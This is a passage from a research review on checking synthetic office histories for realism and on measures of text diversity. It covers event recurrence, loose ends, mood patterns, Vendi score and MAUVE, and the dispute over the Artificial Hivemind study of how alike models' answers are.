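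These choices make sense in a memory test, which needs clear facts and questions with one right answer. *Convomem Benchmark* (2025) deliberately gives all its conversations the same style so that a memory system can't use style to find the important ones. Not every project leaves out routine. Rathi and colleagues plan everyday exchanges alongside each quarter's main events in their DolphinBench histories, though they concede that the histories may lack the variety of real conversations.

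The interests of real Kuaishou users changed much more from day to day than those of LoCoMo's characters, which seems at first to contradict the idea that real lives are more repetitive. Chen and colleagues listed the categories of interest in each user's activity every day and measured how much the list changed by the next day. If a user's categories are cooking, football and phones on Monday, and cooking and cars on Tuesday, one of the four categories appears on both days, so the change is 0.75. The average change was 0.63 for the Kuaishou users and 0.17 for LoCoMo's characters.

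The two sources are very different, because a person scrolling through videos sees many more subjects in a day than two friends discuss in a chat. The result could still hold even if the synthetic histories lack recurring chores. Measuring topics alone would not distinguish repeated subjects from repeated tasks, since a character can talk about painting in every conversation without ever having a recurring task, and a real person can browse dozens of subjects and still pay the rent on the first of every month.

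### Has anyone measured implausible coherence?

A history is implausibly coherent if it fits together better than a real life does. In such a history, every quarrel has a clear cause, every plan reaches a conclusion, and nobody misremembers an earlier agreement. The rules for making synthetic histories encourage this. DyadMem's prompt requires a traceable reason for every change of mood, and Qing and colleagues used a model to reject histories in which a user's age or circumstances conflicted.

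The evidence that synthetic histories are too coherent comes mainly from such rules and from indirect measures. None of these studies counted contradictions or unfinished matters in matched sets of real and synthetic histories. *Style over Story* (2025) cites evidence that model writing is more internally consistent than human writing, but that evidence concerns style, and a text with a consistent style can still contradict itself on facts.

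In *Spoiler Alert*, Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring overly tidy plots. They stopped each story after every sentence, had a model predict the ending 100 times, and calculated the share of wrong predictions. Once the model had seen at least 80 per cent of a story, the share was still 0.607 for *New Yorker* fiction, but only 0.215 for stories written by ten leading models. Two collections of amateur stories scored 0.311 and 0.375, which suggests that professional skill explains only part of the gap.

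The researchers also looked at what happened after a story suddenly became harder to predict. Over the next ten positions, uncertainty fell as low as 52 per cent of its peak in the *New Yorker* stories and 23 per cent in the model stories. The model stories soon resolved most of the uncertainty they introduced. The predictions also came from a language model, so some of the difference may arise because models can easily predict one another's writing.

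A popular benchmark that uses a model as the judge nevertheless scored recent models' stories above the *New Yorker* fiction. A laboratory that uses a model to pick its best sample histories could therefore choose the tidiest ones.

Zhang and colleagues provide indirect evidence from ordinary conversations. They had a model list each user's lasting traits, then asked people to check them. The proportion of doubtful or wrong traits was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for synthetic ones. In over half of the uncertain cases, the model had overgeneralised, for example by deciding that someone was learning French because they had once asked for a translation. Synthetic users seem to behave more like their descriptions than real users do, since real users leave scattered evidence about who they are.

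Some synthetic histories deliberately include contradictions, mistakes and changed decisions. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) describes conversations spread over 18 simulated months in which users openly retract some statements and contradict others without saying so. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *GroupMemBench*, generated workplace group chats in which about 5 per cent of messages contain a mistake or wander off topic, about 25 per cent of replies express disagreement or only conditional agreement, and some teams reverse earlier decisions. Their scores were close to those of the researchers' own group chats, collected over a month, on most of six qualities, including naturalness and diversity. But GPT-5 both wrote the synthetic chats and judged them, and the scores don't show whether mistakes and reversals occur as often as in real offices.

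### Checks on a history

The laboratory can turn these findings into five counts and make each count on both its synthetic histories and some real office records. The real users can run the same labelling program on their own computers and send back only the totals, so they don't have to hand over their messages. People should check a sample of the labels in both sets, because the program may label tidy synthetic text more accurately than real messages.

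**Recurring events.** The program gives each request or event a short label, such as "move the team meeting" or "chase an invoice". The laboratory then calculates the share of events whose label has already appeared in the same history. If 400 events have 60 different labels, 340 are repeats, or 85 per cent; with 380 labels, only 5 per cent are repeats. Longer histories naturally contain more repeats, so the real and synthetic histories should be equally long. It also helps to count how many histories contain each label. A chore that appears 25 times in one history could be that user's routine, while an unusual crisis that appears once in each of 180 histories probably comes from the generator.

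When counting quiet days, the laboratory should record days with no messages separately from days with only routine requests. Ten user messages per working day is a sensible average, but a history with exactly ten every day has no holidays, sick leave or rush before a deadline. The laboratory can compare the busiest and quietest weeks in synthetic and real histories, as well as the share of days with no messages.

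**Loose ends.** A reader picks 50 promises, complaints or plans from the first four months of a history, which leaves each at least two months to reach a conclusion. The reader then records whether each one was finished, openly abandoned or never mentioned again, and how long any conclusion took. When Chen and colleagues traced 180 purchases and similar decisions back through users' logs, over 60 per cent depended on something that had happened more than three days earlier. If every problem in a history ends on the day it begins, the generator is probably writing each day as a separate episode.

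Some contradictions are errors by the generator, such as a user attending meetings in two cities at once, and the laboratory should fix them. Others reflect things people do, such as forgetting a decision, changing their minds without saying so, or giving two colleagues different accounts of a delay. These should stay, at roughly the rate found in the real records. It also helps to record whether anyone in the history notices the contradiction, because people in real offices often don't.

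**Mood over time.** The entropy formula measures how varied each user's moods are, but not their order. Someone who is cheerful for three months and miserable for three has the same entropy as someone who alternates every day. Lee and colleagues therefore also measured how often consecutive messages had the same emotion, which ranged from 24 to 68 per cent among their real speakers. The laboratory can also graph each user's weekly share of negative messages. If most of the 200 users' moods dip in the same month and recover by the end, the histories share an emotional plot even if their events have different names.

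## Computing measures of diversity

After labelling the events in its histories, the laboratory can summarise the labels in a single number. It can do the same for wording and for meaning. Which of two corpora scores as more varied often depends on the number used, because each number leaves out most of what a reader would notice.

### Counting kinds of events

Suppose the laboratory labels the main event in each of ten histories. Seven are quarrels with a client, two are missed deadlines and one is an office move. There are three kinds of event, but a plain count gives the single office move as much weight as the seven quarrels. The effective number takes the shares into account:

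D = exp(−Σ p × ln p)

Here p is the share of histories with a given event and ln is the natural logarithm. The shares contribute 0.7 × 0.357 = 0.250, 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.322 and 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.230. These products add up to 0.80, and exp(0.80) is about 2.2, so the ten histories are as diverse as a set with 2.2 equally common events.

Ecologists use a family of effective numbers, called Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to rare kinds. At order 0, every kind counts equally and the effective number is 3. Order 1 is the formula above. Order 2 is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, or 1/0.54, which is about 1.9. At the highest order, only the most common kind matters, and the effective number is 1/0.7, or about 1.4. The low orders are better suited to a laboratory worried about missing rare events, although they also depend most on how many histories it has labelled.

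An effective number near 2 can come from two equally common events or from one dominant event and several rare ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore read it together with the share of the most common kind (70 per cent in this example). The effective number also depends on the labels. Labelling quarrels about invoices separately from quarrels about deliveries gives a higher number for the same histories, so the laboratory should fix its list of labels before it compares two corpora.

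### Counting repeated words and phrases

The oldest surface measure is the type-token ratio, the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. "The report was late and the client was angry" has nine words, seven of them distinct, so its ratio is 0.78. The ratio falls as a text gets longer, because writers keep reusing common words.

The moving-average form, which Kendro and colleagues used on essays, limits this effect by averaging the ratio over a moving window of fixed length. But the measure then detects only repetition within the window, so two hundred copies of one history, joined end to end, would score almost exactly the same as a single copy. Guo and colleagues avoided the moving average for this reason when they measured variety across a collection.

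Distinct-n applies the type-token ratio to sequences of n words:

distinct-n = number of different n-word sequences ÷ total number of n-word sequences

"Can you move the meeting" and "can you move the call" contain eight two-word sequences, five of them different, so distinct-2 is 5/8, or about 0.63. Computed over a whole corpus, the measure detects phrases that recur across texts, but it doesn't distinguish a phrase that one user repeats from a phrase that many users share.

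Self-repetition separates those cases. For each text, a program takes every four-word sequence and counts how many other texts contain it. The text's score is

log(1 + sum of those counts)

and the corpus score is the average over all texts. If "quick question for you" appears in 150 other histories and nothing else in the text recurs, the score is log(151), or about 5.0. A text with 150 different phrases that each appear in one other history gets the same score, so the laboratory still has to read the list of phrases.

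Self-BLEU compares texts in pairs. BLEU is a score from machine translation that measures how many of a text's one- to four-word sequences also occur in a reference text, with a penalty if the text is short. It combines the four proportions p₁ to p₄ by a geometric mean:

BLEU = length penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Self-BLEU scores each text in a corpus against the others and averages the results, so a high value means the texts are alike. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) computed it for news summaries by six models, and every score fell between 0 and 0.05, since summaries of different articles have few long phrases in common. Self-BLEU and similar pairwise scores are also slow to compute, with estimated running times of 48 to 800 hours for datasets of about 50,000 instructions. The office corpus has about 260,000 messages, so the laboratory could compare only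 a sample.

A compression program such as gzip is much faster. It shortens a file by replacing a string of characters with a pointer to an earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more:

compression ratio = original size ÷ compressed size

A file that shrinks from 300 kilobytes to 100 has a ratio of 3, and a higher ratio means more repetition. Some descriptions invert the fraction, which reverses this. Replacing each word with its part of speech before compressing the file measures the repetition of sentence patterns. In the news summaries, this version showed more differences between human and model text than any other score.

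gzip looks back only about 32 kilobytes, or between 5,000 and 6,000 English words. Six months of messages usually exceed that, so gzip can't match a phrase in one history with the same phrase in the next. A compressor with a longer range, such as xz, avoids the problem.

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* also tested which of these scores are redundant. The compression ratio correlated strongly with most of the others, while self-repetition and self-BLEU were more independent. The study recommends reporting all three, along with the part-of-speech ratio and text length. It compared the scores with each other and with two standard measures of summary quality, but not with human judgements of diversity, so it doesn't establish that any of them matches what people mean by diversity.

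Surface measures can also score paraphrases as more diverse than sentences that describe different situations. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) gives an example with two sets of four sentences about a couple, a dog and a park. One set describes changing situations, including one in which the couple leaves the dog behind. The other describes the same daily walk four times in different words. Self-BLEU, inverted so that higher means more varied, was 0.486 for the changing situations and 0.593 for the paraphrases.

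### Measuring differences in meaning

Embeddings are meant to solve this problem, because paraphrases have similar vectors. The simplest measure built on them is mean pairwise cosine similarity, which for n texts is:

mean similarity = (sum of cos(i, j) over all pairs) ÷ (n(n − 1)/2)

Rao's quadratic entropy is the average difference between two texts drawn at random, when the same text can be drawn twice:

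Q = Σ pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ

Here the sum covers every combination of texts i and j, each p is a text's share of the corpus, and d is the distance between the two texts. With cosine distance and equal shares, Q is (n − 1)/n times one minus the mean similarity. For two texts with similarity 0.8, Q is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Reporting both Q and the mean similarity is therefore redundant, since Q can be calculated from the mean similarity and n.

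*The Vendi Score* (2022) converts similarities into an effective number without needing labels. It puts the similarities of all pairs into a table with n rows and n columns, with 1 for each text compared with itself, and divides every entry by n. It then finds the table's eigenvalues, a set of n numbers that add up to 1 and describe how the texts spread over independent directions. One large eigenvalue means that nearly all the vectors point the same way. The score applies the formula for the effective number to these eigenvalues:

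Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ × ln λ)

For two texts with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If s is 0.8, they are 0.9 and 0.1. They contribute 0.095 and 0.230 to the entropy, so the score is exp(0.325), or about 1.4. The score ranges from 1 for two identical texts to 2 for two texts with a similarity of 0.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi score to the other Hill numbers, so a user can choose how much weight to give to rare content. Karouzos and colleagues point out that a Vendi score and a mean cosine similarity tend to agree when they are computed from the same similarities, so one does not independently confirm the other.

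Effective rank applies the same formula to the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix instead, which describes how the texts vary around their average. Subtracting the average removes whatever all the texts have in common. The result measures how many directions the texts differ in but does not measure how far apart they are. Two texts that differ at all have an effective rank of 1, whether their similarity is 0.1 or 0.99.

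Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 models write metaphors about twelve topics and found that a topic's diversity ranking could depend heavily on the measure. "Time" was the least diverse topic by Rao's quadratic entropy within each model, but close to the most diverse by effective rank, because the small differences between its metaphors pointed in many directions.

Telling the models to write as a poet known for startling images raised the average effective rank within each model from 17.4 to 28.9. But when another model labelled the idea in each metaphor, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant. The labelling model couldn't classify about 40 per cent of the answers to the strongest rewordings, compared with 20 per cent for the plain prompt, so the count of ideas is uncertain too.

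### How an average hides a lost tail

Suppose one corpus contains 90 copies of the same story and ten stories that have nothing in common with it or with each other. Another contains a hundred rephrasings of a single story, with a similarity of 0.81 between every pair. The formulas above give these results:

| Measure | 90 copies and 10 unrelated stories | 100 rephrasings of one story |
|---|---|---|
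| Mean pairwise similarity | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Rao's quadratic entropy | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Vendi score | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| Effective rank | 5.7 | 99 |
| Effective number of labelled stories | 1.7 | 1 |

The mean similarity doesn't distinguish the two corpora. Schaeffer and colleagues make the same criticism of studies that report only an average, since a few different answers may barely change it. The Vendi score and effective rank are both higher for the rephrasings, because a hundred small differences in wording add up. Only the labels show that the corpus with eleven stories is more diverse.

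The case is artificial, since real rephrasings are not all equally similar, but it is a reason to look at the whole distribution of similarities as well as the average. The laboratory can list each history's nearest neighbour to find near-copies, then read the histories that are least similar to the rest. If a new version of the generator produces no such outliers, it may have lost rare kinds of experience even if the average is unchanged.

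### Comparing a corpus with a reference and with its prompts

All the measures so far describe one corpus at a time. MAUVE compares two, usually one by people and one by a model. A program embeds the texts of both, sorts the embeddings into clusters, and works out what share of each corpus falls into each cluster. Call the human shares P and the model shares Q. The program mixes them in every proportion,

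R = λP + (1 − λ)Q

with λ running from 0 to 1, and measures how far P and Q each are from the mixture. The distance from P is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p × ln(p/r), and the distance from Q has the same form. One grows when people write texts that the model rarely writes, and the other when the model writes texts that people rarely write. The program converts each distance D to exp(−cD), where c is a fixed constant, and plots the pairs of values as a curve. The area under the curve is the MAUVE score, which is 1 when the two sets of shares are identical.

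A rare event can be missing from the synthetic corpus with little effect on this score. Suppose 2 per cent of real histories involve a dispute over pay, no synthetic history does, and everything else matches. The divergences of the two corpora from an equal mixture of both are only 0.004 and 0.010, so MAUVE stays close to 1. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) likewise warn that a model can do well on such comparisons while concentrating on a narrower set of valid outputs.

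They use conditional entropy instead, which removes the variety already present in the prompts:

H(output | prompt) = H(prompt, output) − H(prompt)

Suppose a generator writes ten histories. The five from a prompt about a difficult client all contain a quarrel, and the five from a prompt about a busy quarter all contain a missed deadline. The effective number of events across all ten is 2. But the entropy of the prompts and events together is the same as the entropy of the prompts alone, so the conditional entropy of events given the prompt is 0. Its exponential is 1, because the generator wrote only one kind of event for each prompt.

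For texts without labels, Wu and Farnia calculate both entropies from eigenvalues, as in the Vendi score. They multiply the similarity of each pair of prompts by the similarity of the corresponding outputs, find the entropy of the resulting table, and subtract the entropy of the table of prompt similarities. This works even if the data contain only one output per prompt, as most human records do. They used it to compare open models with their training text.

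The formula can't measure diversity among outputs whose prompts are unrelated. If two outputs with a similarity of 0.8 come from the same prompt, the exponential of the conditional entropy is 1.4, the same as the ordinary Vendi score. If their prompts have a similarity of 0, it is 1, whatever the outputs contain. A laboratory that uses each of 200 unrelated prompts once therefore can't learn much from this measure. It needs several outputs from each prompt, or prompts that resemble one another.

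### Matching length and corpus size

Text length can reverse a comparison of how repetitive models and people are. In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) gave models 100 creative-writing prompts that people had already answered. The human answers had a self-repetition score of 0.55, while DeepSeek-V3's scored 0.86, with higher scores meaning more repetition. When the prompt told the models to keep to about the length of the human answer, DeepSeek-V3's score fell to 0.11 and Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 1.89 to 0.52. A length limit also changes what a model writes, so some of the drop may be a real reduction in repetition.

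Answer length also affects comparisons between models. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) points out that post-training tends to make answers longer, and that diversity measures based on word sequences fall with length even if the content remains varied. A post-trained model can therefore appear less diverse than its base model partly because it writes more.

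Cutting every text to the length of the shortest makes the scores comparable, but it discards repetition that occurs late in a long text. It can also change how the models rank. Among the news summaries, StableLM's were the longest and had the highest compression ratio, but after truncation Llama-2's had the highest.

The Vendi score also depends on the number of texts. If every pair of texts has a similarity of 0.8, the score is 1.4 for two texts, 2.4 for ten, 4.1 for a hundred and 4.7 for two hundred. A corpus of 200 synthetic histories would therefore look more diverse than 100 real ones even if the texts in both were equally alike.

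Ecologists deal with unequal samples by repeatedly drawing smaller samples of equal size, a method called rarefaction. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) used it to compare the early and late parts of long exchanges between models. It took the same number of tokens from each part, averaged a normalised Vendi score over 200 draws, and found a drop from 0.716 to 0.696. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change (−0.038 to −0.003) excludes zero. Unequal samples could easily create or hide a drop that small.

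The laboratory can do the same with histories by drawing equal numbers of real and synthetic ones and equal amounts of text from each. A random sample of messages works for counting phrases but not recurring events. A weekly request that appears 26 times in six months will appear about five times in a random fifth of the messages, and a monthly one about once. To measure recurrence, the laboratory needs complete histories or continuous stretches of the same length.

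### When noise and topic affect the score

Random errors make text harder to predict, which raises its score on many measures of diversity. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala tested this by asking models for deliberately nonsensical sentences and by shuffling the words of sensible ones. Measures based on shared word sequences gave high diversity scores even to random sentences. They worked well when all the sentences were high-quality, but often failed when the quality was low. Measures based on embeddings were reliable in both conditions.

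That test used GPT-4o's rating of each set as the standard, and these ratings agreed with human choices 80.6 per cent of the time. The researchers had first asked the model to pick the more diverse of two sets, but it chose the second set in 87 per cent of cases, so they had it score each set separately. A laboratory that uses a model as a judge should check for the same bias.

Embeddings have a different weakness, as they mix the idea of a text with its topic, language and format. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, the median similarity was about 0.11 between answers to unrelated prompts and 0.70 between answers to the same prompt that a labelling model judged to express different ideas. All 200 office histories concern email, calendars and documents, so they will score as fairly similar whatever happens in them.

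Diversity scores also depend on the embedding model. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, found that an embedding trained to recognise writing style could not measure variety of subject. Even among embeddings meant to represent meaning, the same diversity measure could work well with one and badly with another. The laboratory can test an embedding by having people change only the format of a few histories and only the events in a few others. If the format changes move the score more than the event changes do, the embedding is unsuitable.

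### Tests against human judgement and known diversity

In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) built a test of diversity measures with a known right answer. They asked people to write five responses to a prompt that differed as much as possible in content, then to choose one of those responses and rephrase it five times. Both sets vary in wording, but only the first varies in content. For example, if the prompt asks what someone missed in the first 20 minutes, the first set might range from "nothing" to "everything", while the second gives five ways of saying "not much".

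Tevet and Berant collected 200 sets for each of three tasks and calculated the rank correlation between each measure's scores and the two conditions, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The correlations were between 0.33 and 0.57 for distinct-n, between 0.59 and 0.77 for cosine similarity between sentence embeddings, and between 0.63 and 0.85 for ratings by other people. When they varied a model's temperature instead, distinct-n followed the setting more closely than human ratings did. They concluded that temperature had mostly changed the wording, at least in the older models they used.

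Later work broadly supports that ranking of the measures. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) used the same data to test a score based on the probability a model assigns to the responses. Sentence embeddings still separated high-diversity from low-diversity sets more accurately, by 3.7 to 21 percentage points. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) had people decide whether the two answers in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different. The correlation with their majority vote was 0.78 for embeddings, 0.63 for vocabulary and 0.28 for gzip compression. Models used as judges reached 0.90 or more when the researchers specified what kind of difference mattered for each task, such as plot or opinion.

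Human ratings also have flaws. Tevet and Berant's early trials suggested that people give low diversity ratings to poor writing and struggle to judge more than ten responses at once. Tevet and Berant therefore had raters score the quality of one response first, then told them to ignore quality when rating diversity. The same bias may have affected the ratings in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026). One method's stories scored 1.8 out of 5 for quality, and people rated their diversity lower, relative to other methods, than the automatic measure did. Cosine distance matched the people's ranking less well than the study's own diversity score did. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), rankings by Vendi score agreed with the majority of human judges 87 per cent of the time, but all the proposals being compared had met a basic standard of quality.

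Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding measures on data whose diversity they controlled. They built collections of 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia and changed one property at a time: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were divided among them, or how different the topics were. A good measure had to rank the collections correctly by diversity. Mean pairwise distance did poorly on real text, and they advise against using it. Graph entropy, which links texts into a network and then measures the network, did best overall, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The Vendi score averaged 0.77, and they recommend it as the next choice when no single property matters most. No measure responded to only one property.

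The tests used sentences rather than documents, and about 18 per cent of the sentences in a checked sample weren't about their assigned topic. None of these studies used a history close to six months long. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet validated a measure of similarity in meaning at the scale at which researchers now make claims about it.

### A small set of measures for the office histories

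Scores for diversity of vocabulary, grammar and meaning describe different things. When Guo and colleagues compared them across models and tasks, vocabulary had a correlation of −0.14 with meaning and 0.13 with grammar. Only grammar and meaning were moderately correlated, at 0.55. A single average would be simpler, but a gain in one kind of diversity would hide a loss in another.

Self-repetition of four-word sequences is a good measure for wording because it compares histories directly and produces a list of repeated phrases to read. For meaning, the laboratory can use the Vendi score. It makes more sense to embed a one-sentence summary of each history's main events than the whole history, which would blur hundreds of events into one vector. The model that writes the summaries may make them too similar, so it should also summarise the real histories for comparison.

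For events, the laboratory can report the effective number of labelled types and the share of the commonest one. Recurrence within each history, the share of events that repeat an earlier label, needs a separate formula:

recurrence = 1 − (number of different event labels ÷ number of events)

This is one minus the type-token ratio, applied to events instead of words. Recurrence matters because a count over the whole corpus can rank corpora in the wrong order. Suppose one real worker asks four times to move the same meeting and another asks four times about the same invoice, while two synthetic workers each have a quarrel, a missed deadline, a promotion and an office move. The pooled effective number of events is 2 for the real workers and 4 for the synthetic ones, so the synthetic set looks twice as diverse.

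Conditional entropy explains the difference if we treat each history as a prompt. The average entropy within each history gives an effective number of 1 for the real workers and 4 for the synthetic ones. Dividing the pooled number by this gives the effective number of different histories, which is 2 for the real set and 1 for the synthetic set. Each real worker has a distinct routine, while the synthetic workers' histories all contain the same mix of entries. Recurrence is 75 per cent in the real histories and zero in the synthetic ones.

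None of the validation studies tested a measure of recurring events, so people should check it by reading some of the histories with the highest and lowest scores. Using the measures together is most helpful when the laboratory revises its generator. If a new prompt lowers self-repetition but the effective number of events stays at 2.2, the prompt has probably changed the wording but not the plots. If the number of events rises while recurrence falls to nearly zero, the generator may have added variety by removing each worker's routine.

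## Choosing a baseline and the dispute over the Artificial Hivemind study

A diversity score can't show by itself that a corpus is narrow. A mean similarity of 0.8 between 200 histories could be a sign of diversity collapse or could be normal for any 200 accounts of office work. To tell which, a researcher needs a baseline. A 2026 dispute over the Artificial Hivemind study, which examined how similar models' answers are, shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of baseline.

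### The original study

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' answers are when a request has many good answers. From a public collection of chatbot conversations, they had a model pick out about 26,000 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor involving time" and "Name one meaning of life". They chose 100 requests for the main experiments. Each model answered every request 50 times, and the main analysis covers 25 models.

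They then embedded the answers and measured how similar the embeddings were. The average similarity among one model's 50 answers to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Jiang and colleagues called this the Artificial Hivemind. The resemblance between models worried them more than each model's repetition, because switching models may not bring much variety.

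Similarity was only slightly lower for more open-ended requests. It averaged 0.800 for requests that at least one of three people thought had more than 20 reasonable answers, and 0.837 for the rest.

In another test, "Artificial Hivemind" pooled all 1,250 answers to a request and picked out the 50 most alike. On average, those 50 came from about eight models. If every model answered in its own distinct way, they would all have come from one.

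The study's main example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the embeddings of the answers in two dimensions and saw a large cluster of answers comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

The study also collected 31,250 human judgements of the quality of the models' answers, but it didn't ask people to write their own answers to the 100 requests. Automatic scorers, including the reward models developers use in post-training, agreed less with the human judgements when the answers were about equally good. A scorer that favours one of several equally good answers could teach a model to give only that one, although the study didn't test this.

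### A stricter baseline

Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with one reference point, pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined the study using 43 models' answers, which the original researchers had privately shared with them. Their median for unrelated requests, 0.11, fell within that range, but they objected to using such pairs as a baseline.

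One such pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph on what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than these two because they share a subject, and the same would be true of answers written by two people.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of answers that respond to the same request but express different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. They had a language model sort 100 answers to each of 15 requests by core idea. For 50 requests, a program grouped the answers by their embeddings, and the researchers paired answers from different groups. The median similarity of the pairs was 0.70 with the model's labels and 0.72 with the program's groups.

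Of these pairs, 20 per cent with the labels and 32 per cent with the groups scored above 0.8, the level that the original study had treated as a sign of convergence. The typical similarity of different ideas also varied between requests, from 0.26 to 0.90, so a score of 0.8 would be unusually high for only some requests, and no single threshold suits them all.

Similarity was only a modest guide to whether two answers shared an idea. When one pair of answers shared an idea and another pair didn't, the pair that did had the higher similarity about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

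The finding about eight models also lacked a reference point. If the models were indistinguishable and the 50 most similar answers were like a random draw from the 1,250, each of the 25 models would have about an 87.5 per cent chance of appearing at least once, so about 22 would be expected to appear. Eight is closer to the one model expected if every model were distinct. Schaeffer and colleagues call the 22 a rough guide, because the most similar answers are not a random draw, and nobody knows what 25 varied human writers would score.

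They also rejected the original study's conclusion that the remedy had to come from training. That conclusion rested on the failure of one alternative sampling method, min-p, to restore variety. They found that simply rewording a request raised several diversity scores.

### What survived the re-examination

The original answers were still more alike than the pairs in the stricter baseline. Pairs of answers to the same request had a similarity above 0.8 between 1.9 and 3.1 times as often as pairs with different ideas. In the metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected themselves, mostly from newer models, the average similarity within a model was 0.805, in line with the original result.

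This remaining gap doesn't show that models are narrower than people. The stricter baseline contains only pairs with different ideas, while any real group of writers will repeat some ideas. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and plenty of people would choose it too. But the baseline could also hide some of the similarity between models, because both answers in every pair came from models. If models share a style when they write about the same subject, that style raises the baseline.

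Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that the river was a common metaphor for time but found that weaving was rare. They had a language model record everything that each answer compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of 750 new answers and in 90.2 per cent of 2,150 answers from the original researchers' models. Weaving appeared in 3.3 per cent of the original answers, behind the thief at 4.5 per cent. The answers had one dominant idea and a long list of rare ones. The two-dimensional map showed this pattern poorly because two dimensions capture less than a fifth of the variation in the original answers' embeddings.

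Even the rare metaphors came largely from a few models that offered several metaphors in one answer. Among the 617 new answers that used a single metaphor, 85.1 per cent used the river, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.9 instead of 6.2. In the original answers, removing one model that brainstormed long lists cut the effective number from 7.1 to 2.1. The share of the most common metaphor changed much less, so it is safer to compare across corpora.

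Time was also a favourable example. In a separate labelling that allowed one idea per answer, the most common idea accounted for 68 per cent of the answers about time but only 23 per cent of those about nature. Only "change" was more concentrated, at about 72 per cent.

### The revised text

Jiang and colleagues released a revision on 6 October 2026 that states several claims more cautiously. They acknowledge that the score for unrelated requests is not a matched baseline and that embedding similarity may miss some of the creative variation in answers. They describe the river and weaver groups as regions of a two-dimensional projection, and they present changes to training as one part of a solution.

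The revised text still contains the central claim and a reference to the river and weaver as a "dichotomy". It does not cite Schaeffer and colleagues, so it is unclear whether their criticism prompted the changes. Jiang and colleagues do not appear to have published a separate reply.

### Adding human answers

Schaeffer and colleagues said the most valuable next step would be a matched set of human answers. In October 2026, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues came close to providing one in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They used 390 requests in 13 languages from OpenAssistant, a dataset for training chat assistants, in which volunteers had written about three answers to each request. They had 23 models answer each request 50 times and embedded all the answers with the same OpenAI model as the original study.

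The mean similarity was 0.857 for two answers from the same model, 0.750 for answers from two different models and 0.657 for answers from two different people. The last two figures make the fairest comparison, because no person answered the same request 50 times to give a human equivalent of the first.

The score of 0.750 looks like near-total agreement when compared with the 0.11 for unrelated requests, but it is only 0.093 higher than the human score of 0.657. This smaller gap is consistent, since 245 of the 253 pairs of models were more alike than the people were. The eight exceptions all involved very small models whose writing outside English had become incoherent. Basque was the one language in which people's answers were more alike than those of different models.

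The main weakness of this comparison is that the models' answers were much longer than the human ones, averaging 2,337 characters against 585. Davey and colleagues cut every answer to its first 500 characters and embedded the results with a second model. The gap between same-model and human answers barely changed, from 0.143 to 0.134. But they didn't repeat the comparison between different models this way, and cutting answers is a crude way to match their lengths. It shortened 80 per cent of the model answers and only 38 per cent of the human ones, so they were often comparing the opening of a model's answer with a complete human one.

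An earlier study that also had a human baseline, *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025), gave standard creativity tests to people and a range of models. The models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did, even after the researchers controlled for the structure of the answers. Together with the multilingual results, this is good evidence that models' answers vary less than people's on the same task, though the gap is smaller than a comparison with unrelated requests implies.

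Another approach uses each model's own repetition as the baseline. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of answers from the same model with pairs from different models, using 18 models and 279 requests. The two answers in each pair responded to the same request, so any similarity that comes from the request affects both kinds of pair. The average embedding distance was 0.101 within a model and 0.176 between models.

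They also converted each result to a scale on which 0 means as different as random pairs, mostly answers to unrelated requests, and 1 means as alike as one model's own answers. The random pairs had a distance of 0.895, so the score was

(0.895 − 0.176) ÷ (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.905

Most of this apparent near-identity comes from the very large distance between random pairs. The distance between models is still 74 per cent greater than the distance within a single model. Qiu and colleagues therefore use the scale to rank measures and report the raw distances beside it. On the same scale, shared word sequences scored 0.341 and opening phrases 0.115, so the models were much easier to tell apart by their wording.

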